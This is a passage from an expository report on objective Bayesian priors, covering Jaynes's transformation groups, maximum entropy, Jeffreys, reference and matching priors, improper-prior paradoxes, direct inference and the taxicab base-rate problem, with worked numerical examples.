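*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) turned this reasoning into a general method. Jaynes required that we assign the same prior probabilities in two problems when we have the same prior information about both. We then look for changes, such as a change of unit, that turn the problem into one we know equally little about. The prior must stay the same under all of these changes, a set of which is called a transformation group. For example, if one person measures the rate of new infections per day and another measures it per week, and neither has any idea of the time scale, they should use the same prior curve, and it must be proportional to 1/rate.

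The method gives a less familiar answer for a proportion θ. Jaynes imagined a large population in which each person has their own probability for a success, and everyone receives the same new evidence. The evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, as a positive test does. Jaynes called the population completely ignorant if its overall spread of opinion is the same afterwards. That requires a flat distribution over the logarithm of the odds, which corresponds to a curve over θ proportional to

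θ^(−1) × (1 − θ)^(−1)

This is the beta formula with a = b = 0, as if the imaginary earlier sample were empty. After 3 infections in 10 tests, the posterior mean is exactly 0.30. After 0 in 10, the posterior is still improper, with nearly all its weight next to zero. Jaynes thought such an extreme conclusion was reasonable for an unlabelled chemical. If one sample dissolves in water, a chemist expects all the others to dissolve too, while Laplace's rule gives the next one only a 2/3 chance. The conclusion is much less reasonable for a town where ten people have tested negative for a disease that we know exists. Jaynes accepted that the flat prior is right when we already know that both outcomes are possible, since his own prior becomes flat after one success and one failure. The user therefore has to decide whether both outcomes are known to be possible before choosing between the two priors.

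### Where symmetry gives no single answer

Bertrand's most famous puzzle asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. If we choose the chord's endpoints uniformly at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3. If we choose its distance from the centre uniformly, the answer is 1/2, and if we choose its midpoint uniformly over the circle's area, it is 1/4.

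In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) argued that the answer is 1/2. Bertrand never said how large the circle was or where it lay, so the answer shouldn't depend on either. If long straws fall across a floor and the midpoints of their chords are spread evenly over one circle, they will not be spread evenly over another circle drawn slightly to one side. Only the rule based on distance from the centre works for every circle. Jaynes and a colleague then threw straws at a five-inch circle, and the results from the 128 that landed across it closely matched the prediction.

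Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same symmetries can produce all three of Bertrand's answers. For example, picking the chord's midpoint at random inside the given circle gives 1/4 whatever the circle's size or position. Jaynes's answer is right for straws because his calculation includes how straws fall, but Bertrand's statement of the problem doesn't mention straws.

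Jaynes admitted that he could not see how to apply the method unambiguously to a puzzle about wine and water. In van Fraassen's version, a glass holds 10 cc of liquid, including at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least 5 cc is water. If we use the logarithmic prior for water's share of the total, which runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the answer is log(0.9/0.5)/log(0.9/0.1), or 0.27. With the same prior for wine's share, it is 0.73. With the same prior for the ratio of wine to water, it is 0.50. All three quantities are positive and none depends on the unit of volume, so we cannot use unit invariance to choose between them. In other problems, the symmetries determine only part of the prior. If we know that the choice of unit doesn't matter, but not whether the choice of zero point does, Jaynes's method fixes the prior for a distribution's spread and leaves the prior for its centre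 open.

Symmetry arguments sometimes predict real frequencies. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon worked out that a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle lengths apart will cross a line with probability 1/π, or about 0.32, if its possible positions and angles are evenly spread. Van Fraassen reports that experiments agree very well with this figure, but he attributes the success to needles happening to fall as the model assumes. I think the straw experiment supports his reading, because a machine could throw straws in a way that produced one of Bertrand's other answers.

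### Maximum entropy

Indifference applies when we know nothing that separates the alternatives. Jaynes wanted a rule that would also work when we know something, such as an average. He took from information theory a measure of how spread out a distribution is, called its entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally probable. The maximum entropy rule is to choose, from all the distributions that agree with what we know, the one with the highest entropy. If we know nothing, the rule gives the same answer as indifference.

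Jaynes's standard example is a die whose average over many rolls was 4.5, when a fair die would average 3.5. The task is to assign probabilities to the faces on the next roll. Maximizing entropy subject to an average of 4.5 makes the probability of face i proportional to x^i, with x about 1.449, so each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one before it. The table compares this solution with two others that have the same average.

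| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 1.614 |
| Rising in equal steps | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.595 |
| Only 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |

One argument for the rule is that the distribution with the highest entropy can come about in the most ways. Tens of millions of times as many sequences of 1,000 rolls have frequencies close to the first row as to the second. But the argument relies on indifference between sequences, meaning that all of them are equally probable to begin with. The same assumption stopped the doctor from learning about the tenth patient.

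The rule can also prevent learning. Suppose we know only that 20% of patients can be expected to test positive. Jaynes shows that the rule then makes the patients independent, each with a 20% chance of testing positive. A positive result for the first patient therefore leaves the forecast for the second at 20%, whereas the Beta(2, 8) prior, which has the same average, raises it to 27%. Jaynes saw the independence as a virtue, because we have no information about any connection between the patients.

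Jaynes restricted the rule to what he called testable information, meaning that we can check whether a proposed distribution agrees with it. "The average is 4.5" is testable. His example of untestable information is that a man called Jones was very pleased to hear that a quantity might be above 100. For continuous quantities, the rule also needs a starting distribution that represents ignorance, which Jaynes took from transformation groups, so the wine and water problem arises again.

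### The clash with conditioning

In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found a conflict between the maximum entropy rule and Bayes' theorem. In the die example, the rule gives a probability of 1/3 to rolling either a 1 or a 6 before we know the average roll. An average of 4.5 raises this to 0.40, and so does an average of 2.5, which gives the same probabilities in reverse order. Every average except 3.5 raises it. But a person who updates by Bayes' theorem must have a present credence equal to the average of the credences they might have later, which was the restraint on Othello. Since the present credence is exactly 1/3 and every possible later one is at least 1/3, the person must be certain in advance that the average roll will be 3.5, and nobody should be certain of that about an unfamiliar die.

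Defenders reply that a statement about an average is not an event like rolling a 6. The original distribution covered only the faces, so it gave no probability to the average and there was nothing to condition on. This avoids the contradiction, but we can ask how probable various averages are before anyone rolls the die, and Bayesians normally answer such questions with a prior. Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that the rule and conditioning agree when we start from a uniform prior and learn only that certain events have or haven't happened. He also proved that no exchangeable prior reproduces the rule's forecasts if we read the average in the die problem as Jaynes did. Someone who considers the order of the rolls irrelevant therefore can't both learn by Bayes' theorem and follow the rule. Jon Williamson, a philosopher who has done much to develop Jaynes's approach, accepts that the two can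 conflict and argues that we should then follow the rule instead of conditioning.

### Williamson's three norms

Under Williamson's objective Bayesianism, credences should obey the rules of probability, fit the evidence (calibration), and otherwise be as noncommittal as possible (equivocation). Williamson (2005), in *Philosophies of Probability*, calls the last two norms "empirical" and "logical", and uses maximum entropy to make the logical norm precise. Evidence takes priority over equivocation, as an example from Jakob Bernoulli shows. One of three ships has sunk, and indifference would give each a probability of 1/3. But if one ship was rotten, badly equipped and under an inexperienced captain, it is the most likely to have sunk.

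When evidence conflicts, Williamson lets credences range over the smallest interval that includes all the reports. For example, a penny's symmetry may suggest a 0.50 chance of heads, while its past tosses suggest 0.47 and the mint's estimate is 0.45. Any credence from 0.45 to 0.50 fits the evidence, and equivocation selects the value closest to 1/2, which is 0.50. The same rule can give odd results for a disease. If two equally good surveys put prevalence at 10% and 25%, the rule sets the credence that a random resident is infected at 0.25, whereas pooling surveys of equal size would give 0.175. A third survey that found 1% would leave the credence at 0.25, while one that found 40% would raise it to 0.40.

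Many Bayesians accept calibration without equivocation, and Williamson concedes that evidence can't settle whether to equivocate, since it supports all the credences that calibration allows equally. He and three co-authors have also argued that matching credences to known chances already commits people to indifference, but *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) denies this. His main argument for equivocation is that it is cautious. Suppose a patient's symptoms leave only flu and meningitis, and nothing is known about how common they are. A doctor who gives meningitis a probability of zero may send a dying patient home, while one who gives it 1/2 will not. The example is persuasive against zero, but it doesn't favour 1/2 over 0.1, because even a 10% chance of meningitis is a good reason to test for it when missing it would be so dangerous.

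Equivocation also depends on language. Someone who can describe a book only as colourful or not colourful gives "not colourful" a probability of 1/2. Someone with separate words for red, blue and green has eight combinations. If they treat these as equally likely, they give "none of the three" a probability of 1/8. Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská suggested adding the definition "colourful means red, blue or green" to the evidence. Williamson reports that this restores the answer of 1/2, but a direct count still gives 1/8, because the definition leaves eight combinations and the book is not colourful in only one of them.

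Williamson's own reply is more promising. He argues that a language carries knowledge about the world, so people who speak different languages have different evidence and may have different priors. He also cites a result that, under modest conditions, the only method that never depends on language is to permit every credence that fits the evidence. Critics who demand complete language independence would therefore have to drop equivocation.

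### Accuracy and risk

Richard Pettigrew's 2016 argument for indifference makes the appeal to caution more precise. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* identifies him as a defender of a strong form of the principle of indifference, on which a person with no evidence should give equal credence to every possibility they recognise. Pettigrew starts from Joyce's accuracy argument, which doesn't choose between coherent priors, and adds the rule that people without evidence should minimise their worst possible error.

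A doctor with credence p in flu and 1 − p in meningitis has a total squared error of 2(1 − p)² if the patient has flu and 2p² if the patient has meningitis. At p = 0.9 the errors are 0.02 and 1.62. At p = 0.5 they are both 0.5, and any other credence makes one of them larger, so a credence of 1/2 minimises the worst error. With n possibilities, a credence of 1/n in each minimises it.

This justifies indifference without relying on intuitions about symmetry, but it assumes a strong aversion to risk. A doctor willing to risk a large error for the chance of a very small one could reasonably choose a credence of 0.9. Pettigrew has since argued that rational people can have different attitudes to such risks and therefore different priors. The argument for indifference also still depends on how the alternatives are chosen. If the doctor divides meningitis into bacterial and viral forms, there are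 three possibilities, and the recommended credence in flu falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

### Must the same evidence give the same prior?

Bandyopadhyay and Brittan classify Jaynes and Williamson as strong objectivists and dispute two of their claims. One is that all scientific inference is logical, in the sense that it follows the rules of deduction or probability. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan object that this confuses belief with evidence. In the diagnostic test, for example, a positive result is equally strong evidence in the general population and in the specialist clinic but justifies very different credences. A strong objectivist could accept this distinction and reply that the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is a ratio of probabilities.

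The other claim, that two people with the same background information must have the same prior, is harder to defend. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan argue that strong objectivists have no account of "same background information" that doesn't assume what they need to prove. Williamson's reply about language is open to the same objection. If two people's priors for the colourful book differ, he can say that their languages gave them different information. But unless we can check what they know without looking at their priors, no disagreement could be evidence against the claim.

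Bandyopadhyay and Brittan prefer a weaker constraint, which requires simpler hypotheses to have higher priors but doesn't fix the numbers. If a scientist is choosing between a straight line, a quadratic curve and a cubic curve to describe some data, priors of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125 satisfy the constraint, and so do 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09, with the rest of the probability going to more complicated curves. The odds in favour of the line over the quadratic are 2 to 1 under the first set and about 2.7 to 1 under the second. If the data favoured the quadratic by a factor of 2.3, a scientist with the first set of priors would then consider the quadratic more probable than the line, while a scientist with the second would still consider the line more probable.

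## Priors derived from the statistical model: Jeffreys, reference and matching priors

The puzzles about squares, chords and wine all left open which quantity to spread probability evenly over. Unlike those puzzles, a statistical problem usually comes with a model that gives the probability of each possible result for every value of the unknown. Jeffreys's rule uses the model to choose the scale on which probability is spread evenly, and statisticians later found two other ways to get a prior from the model. The three methods usually agree when only one number is unknown, but often disagree when there are several.

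### Fisher information and Jeffreys's rule

Fisher information measures how precisely we can expect data to locate an unknown θ. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of the likelihood, find how sharply it curves at θ, and average over the results that θ would produce:

I(θ) = average of −(d²/dθ²) log P(data | θ)

Suppose we test one patient, who is infected with probability θ. The log-likelihood is log θ if the patient turns out to be infected and log(1 − θ) if not, and the curvatures are 1/θ² and 1/(1 − θ)². Weighting each by its probability gives

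I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/(θ(1 − θ))

The Fisher information from testing one patient is 4 when the prevalence θ is 0.5 and about 101 when θ is 0.01, so a sample of a given size estimates a prevalence near 1% with a much smaller standard error than one near 50%. Testing n patients multiplies the information by n.

Jeffreys's rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For a proportion θ, such as a prevalence, this gives a prior proportional to θ^(−1/2) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2), which is Beta(½, ½). This prior gives a probability of about 20% to prevalences below 10%, compared with 10% under the flat prior.

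The square root makes the rule independent of scale. If we describe the unknown by φ instead of θ, the chain rule of calculus multiplies the slope of the log-likelihood by dθ/dφ and the information by the square of that, so

√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

Jeffreys' prior changes from one scale to another by the same formula as any probability density. An analyst who applies Jeffreys' rule to θ² therefore gets the same prior as one who applies it to θ, so Fisher's complaint about flat priors does not hold for this rule.

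Berger, Bernardo and Sun point out in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism* that the Beta(½, ½) prior for a proportion θ is flat in the angle arcsin √θ. The Fisher information is constant on that scale, so Jeffreys's rule spreads probability evenly over values that the data can distinguish equally well. For an unknown length scale s, the rule gives a prior proportional to 1/s, which Jaynes also derived by requiring that the choice of unit not matter.

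The Jeffreys prior for a proportion, Beta(½, ½), has some empirical support. Berger (2005), in *Objective Bayesian Statistical Inference*, describes how Egon Pearson in 1925 collected many observed proportions from different experiments and estimated the distribution they came from. Pearson recommended a prior close to this one, although another collection of experiments might have led to a different recommendation.

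### Reference priors

In 1979 the Spanish statistician José Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that leaves the most for the data to teach us. The information we expect from an experiment is the average of

log (posterior density / prior density)

over the values of θ that the prior allows and the data they would produce. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. Testing one patient yields an expected 0.28 bits under the flat prior and 0.44 bits under Beta(½, ½).

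The prior that maximises the information expected from one test gives probability 1/2 to a prevalence of exactly 0 and 1/2 to a prevalence of exactly 1. It yields a full bit, because one test then settles the question, but nobody would want to use it. Bernardo avoided such priors by imagining that the experiment is repeated more and more times. His reference prior maximises the information that endless repetition would supply, which he called the missing information. This gives Jeffreys's prior for a single continuous unknown in a well-behaved model, and the maximum entropy prior for an unknown with finitely many possible values.

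The reference prior method also works in some models where Jeffreys's rule fails. Suppose buses run every θ minutes and a passenger who arrives at a random moment waits 6 minutes. The longest possible wait depends on θ, so the Fisher information is not defined. The reference prior is 1/θ. The likelihood is also 1/θ when θ is at least 6, so the posterior is proportional to 1/θ² and the probability that θ exceeds c minutes is 6/c. The passenger can be 95% sure that the buses are less than 120 minutes apart.

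Reference priors can be very hard to calculate for complicated models, and there have been several recent attempts to automate the calculation. *Variational inference for approximate objective priors using neural networks* (2025) trains a neural network to approximate the reference prior by maximising the information directly.

### Matching priors

The passenger's conclusion can also be justified without a prior. A passenger who always says the gap between buses is less than 20 times their wait will be wrong only when they wait less than a twentieth of the gap, which happens 5% of the time however long the gap is. The interval therefore has exactly 95% coverage, meaning it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A matching prior is one whose posterior probabilities agree with coverage in this way.

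Exact agreement between posterior probability and coverage is common in models with enough symmetry, but elsewhere the agreement is usually only approximate. With almost any prior that rules nothing out, the gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers proved in 1963 that, for one unknown in a well-behaved model, Jeffreys's prior is the only one for which the gap for one-sided intervals shrinks as fast as 1/n. This is a good argument for the prior because it appeals to people who don't accept Jeffreys's reasons for using it. It also helped Berger persuade a psychiatrist to use Jeffreys priors for diagnostic tests.

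Coverage alone can be a poor guide to how confident to be after seeing particular data. Berger and colleagues give the example of two readings, each equally likely to be one unit too high or too low. If the readings differ, their average must be the true value. If they agree, subtracting 1 gives the true value half the time. This procedure has 75% coverage overall, but anyone who has seen the readings should be 100% confident if they differ and 50% confident if they agree. A flat prior gives these two figures.

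### Several unknowns

With several unknowns, the Fisher information is a matrix and Jeffreys's rule uses the square root of its determinant, which can give very bad results. Suppose a clinic wants to estimate the variance of a blood pressure device's errors, and takes two readings from each of many patients whose true pressures are also unknown. Under Jeffreys's rule, the estimated variance approaches half the true value as the number of patients grows. Berger uses this model, known as the Neyman–Scott problem, as a warning and notes that the reference prior works well in it.

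Another example from Berger and colleagues has 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. Jeffreys's rule adds half an observation to every category. The 998 empty categories together then count as 499 observations, and the two categories that contain all the data get a combined probability of 4/503, or about 0.8%.

Reference priors avoid this by taking the unknowns one at a time. The analyst chooses a parameter of interest, finds a reference prior for the other unknowns given that parameter, averages them out, and then finds a reference prior for the parameter of interest. In the example, the posterior mean for the category with two observations is 2.5/4, or 0.625, no matter how many other categories there are.

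But the prior then depends on which parameter is of interest. If we make each category the parameter of interest in turn, every empty category gets 0.5/4, or 0.125, and the 1,000 estimates add up to 125.75 instead of 1. Berger replies that objectivity makes sense only relative to a frame of reference, which must include the goal of the analysis. That is reasonable for a single question, but someone who needs all 1,000 probabilities can't use those estimates. For such cases, Berger and colleagues recommend an overall prior, which adds 1/1,000 of an observation to each category. The two occupied categories then get about 0.50 and 0.25.

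*Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (2025) estimates a quantity in many small areas and derives a different matching prior for each area. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) uses a reference prior as well as a Jeffreys prior, because the Jeffreys prior can become intractable when the model contains nuisance parameters.

### Improper priors

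Many of these priors are improper, so Bayes' theorem does not strictly apply to them. Berger replies that the main objective methods check that the posterior is proper and justify it as a limit. Cutting the prior off at a large bound makes it proper. If the original prior gives a proper posterior, the posteriors from the cut-off priors approach it for any given data as the bound increases.

It is important to check that the posterior is proper, because a computer may not show that it is improper. Bernardo describes users of simulation software who obtained "nice pictures of posterior distributions that do not exist" in *Non-informative priors do not exist*, his dialogue with Irony and Singpurwalla (1997). Ramos, Achire Quispe and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution*, found that the Jeffreys and reference priors for their model lead to proper posteriors,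 but that the maximal data information prior, which comes from a third formal rule, does not.

Even a proper posterior can be badly wrong. In an example by Fraser, Monette and Ng, θ is a positive whole number and the observation x is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1 or half of θ, rounded down. (If θ is 1, the last possibility is 1.) If we observe 20, θ must be 10, 40 or 41, and a flat prior gives each a posterior probability of 1/3. For any x, the posterior probability that θ is 2x or 2x + 1 is likewise 2/3. But whatever θ is, it is one of these two values only when x is the halved number, which happens a third of the time.

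The limit argument misses the problem because it considers one data set at a time. A flat prior cut off at a bound K allows mostly large values of θ. When x is about 2θ, the formal posterior gives a probability of 2/3 to values around 4θ, which are usually above K and therefore impossible under the cut-off prior. *The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) sets a stricter test. A prior is permissible if its posterior is proper and some sequence of cut-off priors gives posteriors that approach it on average over the data, not just for each data set. The flat prior fails this test, while 1/θ passes it and gives intervals with the right coverage.

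In *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026) proved that a permissible prior cannot produce a conflict as large as the one between 2/3 and 1/3, where a fixed gap separates the frequentist and posterior probabilities for all data and all θ. Smaller conflicts can remain. Suppose a reading of θ has a normal error with standard deviation 1, and the prior is proportional to 1 + e^θ. The reading is too low exactly half the time whatever the value of θ, but the posterior probability that it is too low is more than half for every reading. This prior is permissible, although it passes the test with some sequences of bounds and fails with others. Berger and colleagues had suspected that the choice of sequence would not matter.

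### The marginalization paradox

Philip Dawid and Mervyn Stone discovered another problem with improper priors in 1972, and published a fuller analysis with James Zidek the next year. Their simplest example involves two rates. Suppose infections occur at random at a rate of φ per day in one town and θφ per day in another, and we want to know the ratio θ. We record how long each town waits for its first infection, and let z be the first town's wait divided by the second's. The distribution of z depends only on θ.

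If we give φ a flat prior and θ a prior π(θ), we can calculate the posterior in two ways:

from both waiting times: proportional to π(θ) × θ/(θ + z)³

from z alone: proportional to π(θ) × θ/(θ + z)²

The first formula depends on the waiting times only through z, so an analyst who knows both times uses the same information as one who knows only z. Yet they can reach different answers. If θ is either 1 or 4, with equal prior probabilities, and both towns wait equally long, the first analyst gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.80 and the second gives it 0.61. This cannot happen with a proper prior. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) traces the error to the assumption that a posterior which doesn't depend on the individual times must also be the posterior given z. That assumption always holds for proper distributions but can fail for improper ones. Here a prior of 1/φ removes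 the disagreement, because both calculations then give the second formula.

Changing the prior can also create a problem, as Berger shows with a correlation coefficient. Suppose we measure two normally distributed quantities, such as height and weight, in a sample of people. The right-Haar prior, which comes from the symmetries of the model, gives a posterior for the true correlation ρ that depends only on the sample correlation r. The distribution of r depends only on ρ. But David Brillinger proved in 1962 that no prior on ρ, combined with the likelihood of r, gives this posterior.

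The posterior is otherwise excellent. Its intervals have exact coverage, and it matches the distribution Fisher derived without a prior by his fiducial method. Berger is surprised that anyone would call such an analysis incoherent. The reference prior for ρ avoids the paradox but loses the exact coverage. Berger and Sun (2008), in *Objective priors for the bivariate normal model*, say they know of no way to choose between the two goals. In the dialogue, Bernardo draws the more general lesson that a model has no single noninformative prior and that each quantity of interest needs its own.

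Berger also argues that subjective Bayesians face a practical version of the paradox. An expert who spends three hours giving opinions about all five unknowns in the correlation model will almost certainly arrive at a different prior for ρ than if they had spent the three hours on ρ alone. This is true, but the expert's answers differ because people cannot state their opinions perfectly. The formal paradox is more serious because it remains even when every calculation is exact.

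### When the design changes the prior

Suppose a doctor reports that 3 of 12 patients were infected. She may have planned to test 12 patients, or she may have kept testing until she found a third infection. If θ is the probability of infection, the likelihoods are 220 × θ³(1 − θ)⁹ and 55 × θ³(1 − θ)⁹ respectively. The constants cancel in Bayes' theorem, so a person whose prior is already fixed reaches the same posterior under either plan. More generally, the likelihood principle requires the same conclusions from any two results with proportional likelihoods.

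Jeffreys's rule violates the likelihood principle because Fisher information averages over all possible results, including those that didn't happen, and the possible results depend on the testing plan. If a doctor plans 12 tests, the information about the infection probability θ is 12/(θ(1 − θ)). If she plans to stop at the third infection, she expects to test 3/θ patients, so the information is 3/(θ²(1 − θ)).

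| Plan | Jeffreys prior, proportional to | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 12 patients | θ^(−1/2) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2) | Beta(3.5, 9.5) | 3.5/13 = 0.269 |
| Stop at the third infection | θ^(−1) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2) | Beta(3, 9.5) | 3/12.5 = 0.240 |

Berger accepts such violations as necessary for objectivity and says they tend to be extremely minor in practice. Here the difference of 0.03 is small compared with the posterior standard deviation of about 0.12. Such a violation can matter more for rare diseases. If 1 of 100 patients is infected, the posterior mean is 1.5% if the doctor planned 100 tests and 1.0% if she stopped at the first infection. A positive result on the diagnostic test from the start of this report, which has a likelihood ratio of 18, would then mean a 21% chance of disease in the first case and 15% in the second.

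Bernardo defends the prior's dependence on experimental design by arguing that a reference posterior describes what we could conclude if our prior knowledge were such that the data dominated it. This hypothetical changes with the experiment, so the prior may change too. That makes the dependence easier to accept, but the posterior then no longer describes what anyone should believe about the patients.

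Jeffreys's rule can give different priors for the same rate, depending on how the data are collected. For the rate of new infections, Jaynes's argument from changes of unit gave a prior proportional to 1/rate. Jeffreys's rule gives the same prior if we measure the time until a fixed number of infections, but one proportional to 1/√rate if we count infections over a fixed period.

Liu shows that the posterior obtained with Jeffreys's rule can depend on the order in which the data are used. Suppose pairs of normal measurements have known means of 0, known variances of 1 and an unknown correlation ρ. We can rewrite each pair as a sum and a difference without losing any information. If we apply Jeffreys's rule to the sums and then update on the differences, the prior is proportional to 1/(1 + ρ). If we start with the differences, it is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), and if we treat all the data together,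 to √(1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²). The same data therefore lead to three different posteriors. A defender of the rule can insist on deriving the prior once, from the whole experiment, but researchers often don't know what data they will collect later.

### Too many rules

An analyst looking for a noninformative prior for a proportion can choose among the flat prior, Jaynes's prior and two Jeffreys priors. Berger admits that the number of competing rules can bewilder a casual user, but he argues that one prior usually performs clearly better than the others, most often the reference prior. But he and Sun later recommended five different priors for the two-variable normal model, with the choice depending on the quantity of interest.

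Choosing a prior is even harder when the unknown is which model to use. *Objective Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (2026) compared eight candidates for a general prior over the models formed by including or excluding each possible explanatory variable. It assessed them on eight desirable properties and could not recommend any for general use.

When a cosmological model has many poorly determined parameters, averaging over them can pull the estimate of an important one away from its value in the most probable combination of parameter values. Cosmologists have tried to correct this shift with Jeffreys priors. *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior* (2026) found that the prior moved the estimates back only slightly. *Alleviating prior dependencies for DESI DR1 clustering fits through reparameterization* (2026), an analysis of a large galaxy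 survey, combined the Jeffreys prior with normal priors to restrain parameters that the Jeffreys prior alone left too uncertain.

### Why a vague proper prior is no safer

Many analysts try to avoid these difficulties by using a proper prior that is very spread out, but this often hides the problem instead of solving it. If the passenger who waited 6 minutes uses a flat prior for the gap between buses, her posterior is improper. Cutting the prior off at 600 minutes makes the posterior proper, with a median of 60 minutes, but cutting it off at 60,000 minutes raises the median to 600. The median depends on the arbitrary bound, whereas the reference prior gives a median of 12 minutes without any bound.

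A vague prior can also be very informative about a quantity that the analyst didn't have in mind. Bernardo's example is the sum of the squares of many unknown means. Suppose 100 treatments have no effect and we measure each effect with an error variance of 1. With a flat prior on each effect, the posterior mean for the sum of the squared effects is about 200, with a standard deviation of about 25, although the true sum is 0. A normal prior with a huge variance gives almost the same answer.

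The best-known problem involves the variance between groups. Suppose five clinics report average results, each with an error variance of 1, and the clinics' true averages differ with an unknown variance τ². The prior 1/τ² gives an improper posterior, although it looks natural because 1/σ² works well for the variance of ordinary measurements. The prior puts infinite weight near τ² = 0, and the likelihood does not fall to zero there because measurement error alone could explain the differences between the clinics.

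The usual substitute is the inverse-gamma prior, which is proportional to

(τ²)^(−1 − ε) × e^(−ε/τ²)

with a small ε such as 0.001. This is a proper distribution, but it approaches 1/τ² as ε shrinks. The table uses data from an example by Berger and colleagues, in which the squared distances of the five reported averages from their mean add up to 5.

| Prior for τ² | Posterior probability that τ² is below 0.1 |
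|---|---|
| 1/√τ² | 17% |
| Inverse-gamma, ε = 0.001 | 55% |
| Inverse-gamma, ε = 0.000001 | 77% |
| Inverse-gamma, ε = 0.000000001 | 84% |

A vaguer prior makes the analyst more confident that the clinics hardly differ, even though the data have not changed. Berger and colleagues recommend 1/√τ², which is equivalent to a flat prior on the standard deviation τ. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, also suggests a flat prior on τ or, when there are few groups, a half-t prior, which gives less weight to large values. The blog post *justify my love* (2018) complained that researchers were still using the inverse-gamma prior with ε = 0.001 and calling it "weakly informative".

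## Turning a population frequency into a prior for one case

The formal rules serve analysts who have no records or choose not to use them. Records usually describe a population, but the prior has to describe one member of it. Suppose 15% of a city's cabs are blue and the rest are green, and last night a cab hit a pedestrian and drove off. Most people would accept 0.15 as the prior probability that this cab was blue, but coherence doesn't require it.

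If the city has 1,000 cabs, 150 of them blue and the rest green, coherence requires only that the probability that a blue cab was involved equals the sum of the probabilities for the 150 individual blue cabs. That sum is 0.15 if every cab in the city has the same probability, 1/1,000. Someone who thinks each blue cab is twice as likely as each green one to have been involved gets 300/1,150, or 0.26, from the same count. Using the population frequency as the prior therefore requires a further judgement that blue cabs are, on average, as likely as the others to be the one in question. A random draw would justify that judgement. Without one, we are relying on the principle of indifference, treating colour as irrelevant because we have no reason to think it matters.

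### Direct inference and the Principal Principle

Philosophers call this step direct inference. Under a common version of the rule, a person who knows that a share r of a group has some property, and who knows nothing else relevant about one member of the group, should have a credence of r that this member has it. Most of the difficulty comes from the condition that the person knows nothing else relevant.

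The American philosopher David Lewis proposed a related rule in 1980, the Principal Principle, which concerns objective chances instead of shares. If P₀ stands for a person's credences before they have any evidence, the rule is

P₀(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x, provided that E is admissible for A

Here E is any other information. It is inadmissible if it bears on A in a way that overrides the chance. The plainest example is information that entails A, and another is information about A's later chance. Lewis gave no exact definition, but he counted facts about the past and present as admissible. If we know for certain that a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.5, a run of earlier heads shouldn't change our credence about the next toss.

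If an official will pick a cab by lot tomorrow, the chance that it will be blue is 0.15, and Lewis's rule requires a credence of 0.15. The rule is harder to apply to last night's accident, because nobody drew the cab by lot, and the share of blue cabs may differ from the chance that a blue cab would be involved. The accident is also over, so the present chance that the cab was blue is either 0 or 1. A juror who doesn't know which must rely on an opinion about what the chance was before the accident, and the count of cabs is only one piece of evidence about that.

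### Does following chances commit us to indifference?

Many subjective Bayesians accept the Principal Principle but reject the principle of indifference. Williamson and his three co-authors, James Hawthorne, Jürgen Landes and Christian Wallmann, argued in 2015 that nobody can consistently do both. Let A be the proposition that tomorrow's cab will be blue, with a known chance of 0.15, and let F be something unrelated about which we have no evidence, such as that a uranium sample will decay within the next hour. Suppose we learn only that A and F are either both true or both false. The four philosophers regard this information as admissible, so our credence in A should stay at 0.15. If f is our credence in F, Bayes' theorem then requires

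0.15 = 0.15f / (0.15f + 0.85(1 − f))

The only solution is f = 1/2. Any other chance strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same result, so a person who follows chances would have to be indifferent about F.

In *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, Pettigrew replies that the information linking A to F is inadmissible. He prefers a version of Lewis's rule, credited to the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which E is admissible for A only if the two are independent under every possible chance distribution. The link fails this test. Someone who is 90% confident that the uranium will decay should become more confident of a blue cab on learning that A and F are either both true or both false, and the right-hand side of the formula gives 0.61. The credence in A stays at 0.15 only if the person's credence in the uranium decaying was already 1/2, so calling the link admissible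 assumes indifference from the start. Pettigrew also proves that a person can obey Levi's version and give the decay a credence other than 1/2. A subjective Bayesian can therefore let known chances fix some priors without accepting a rule for the rest.

### The cab problem

The cabs come from a puzzle that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1972. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, describe, a witness identifies the hit-and-run cab as blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that the witness names each colour correctly 80% of the time. The calculation is

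posterior odds = (0.80/0.20) × (0.15/0.85) = 12/17

so the probability that the cab was blue is 12/29, or 0.41. In 100 such accidents the witness would report a blue cab 29 times and be right 12 times.

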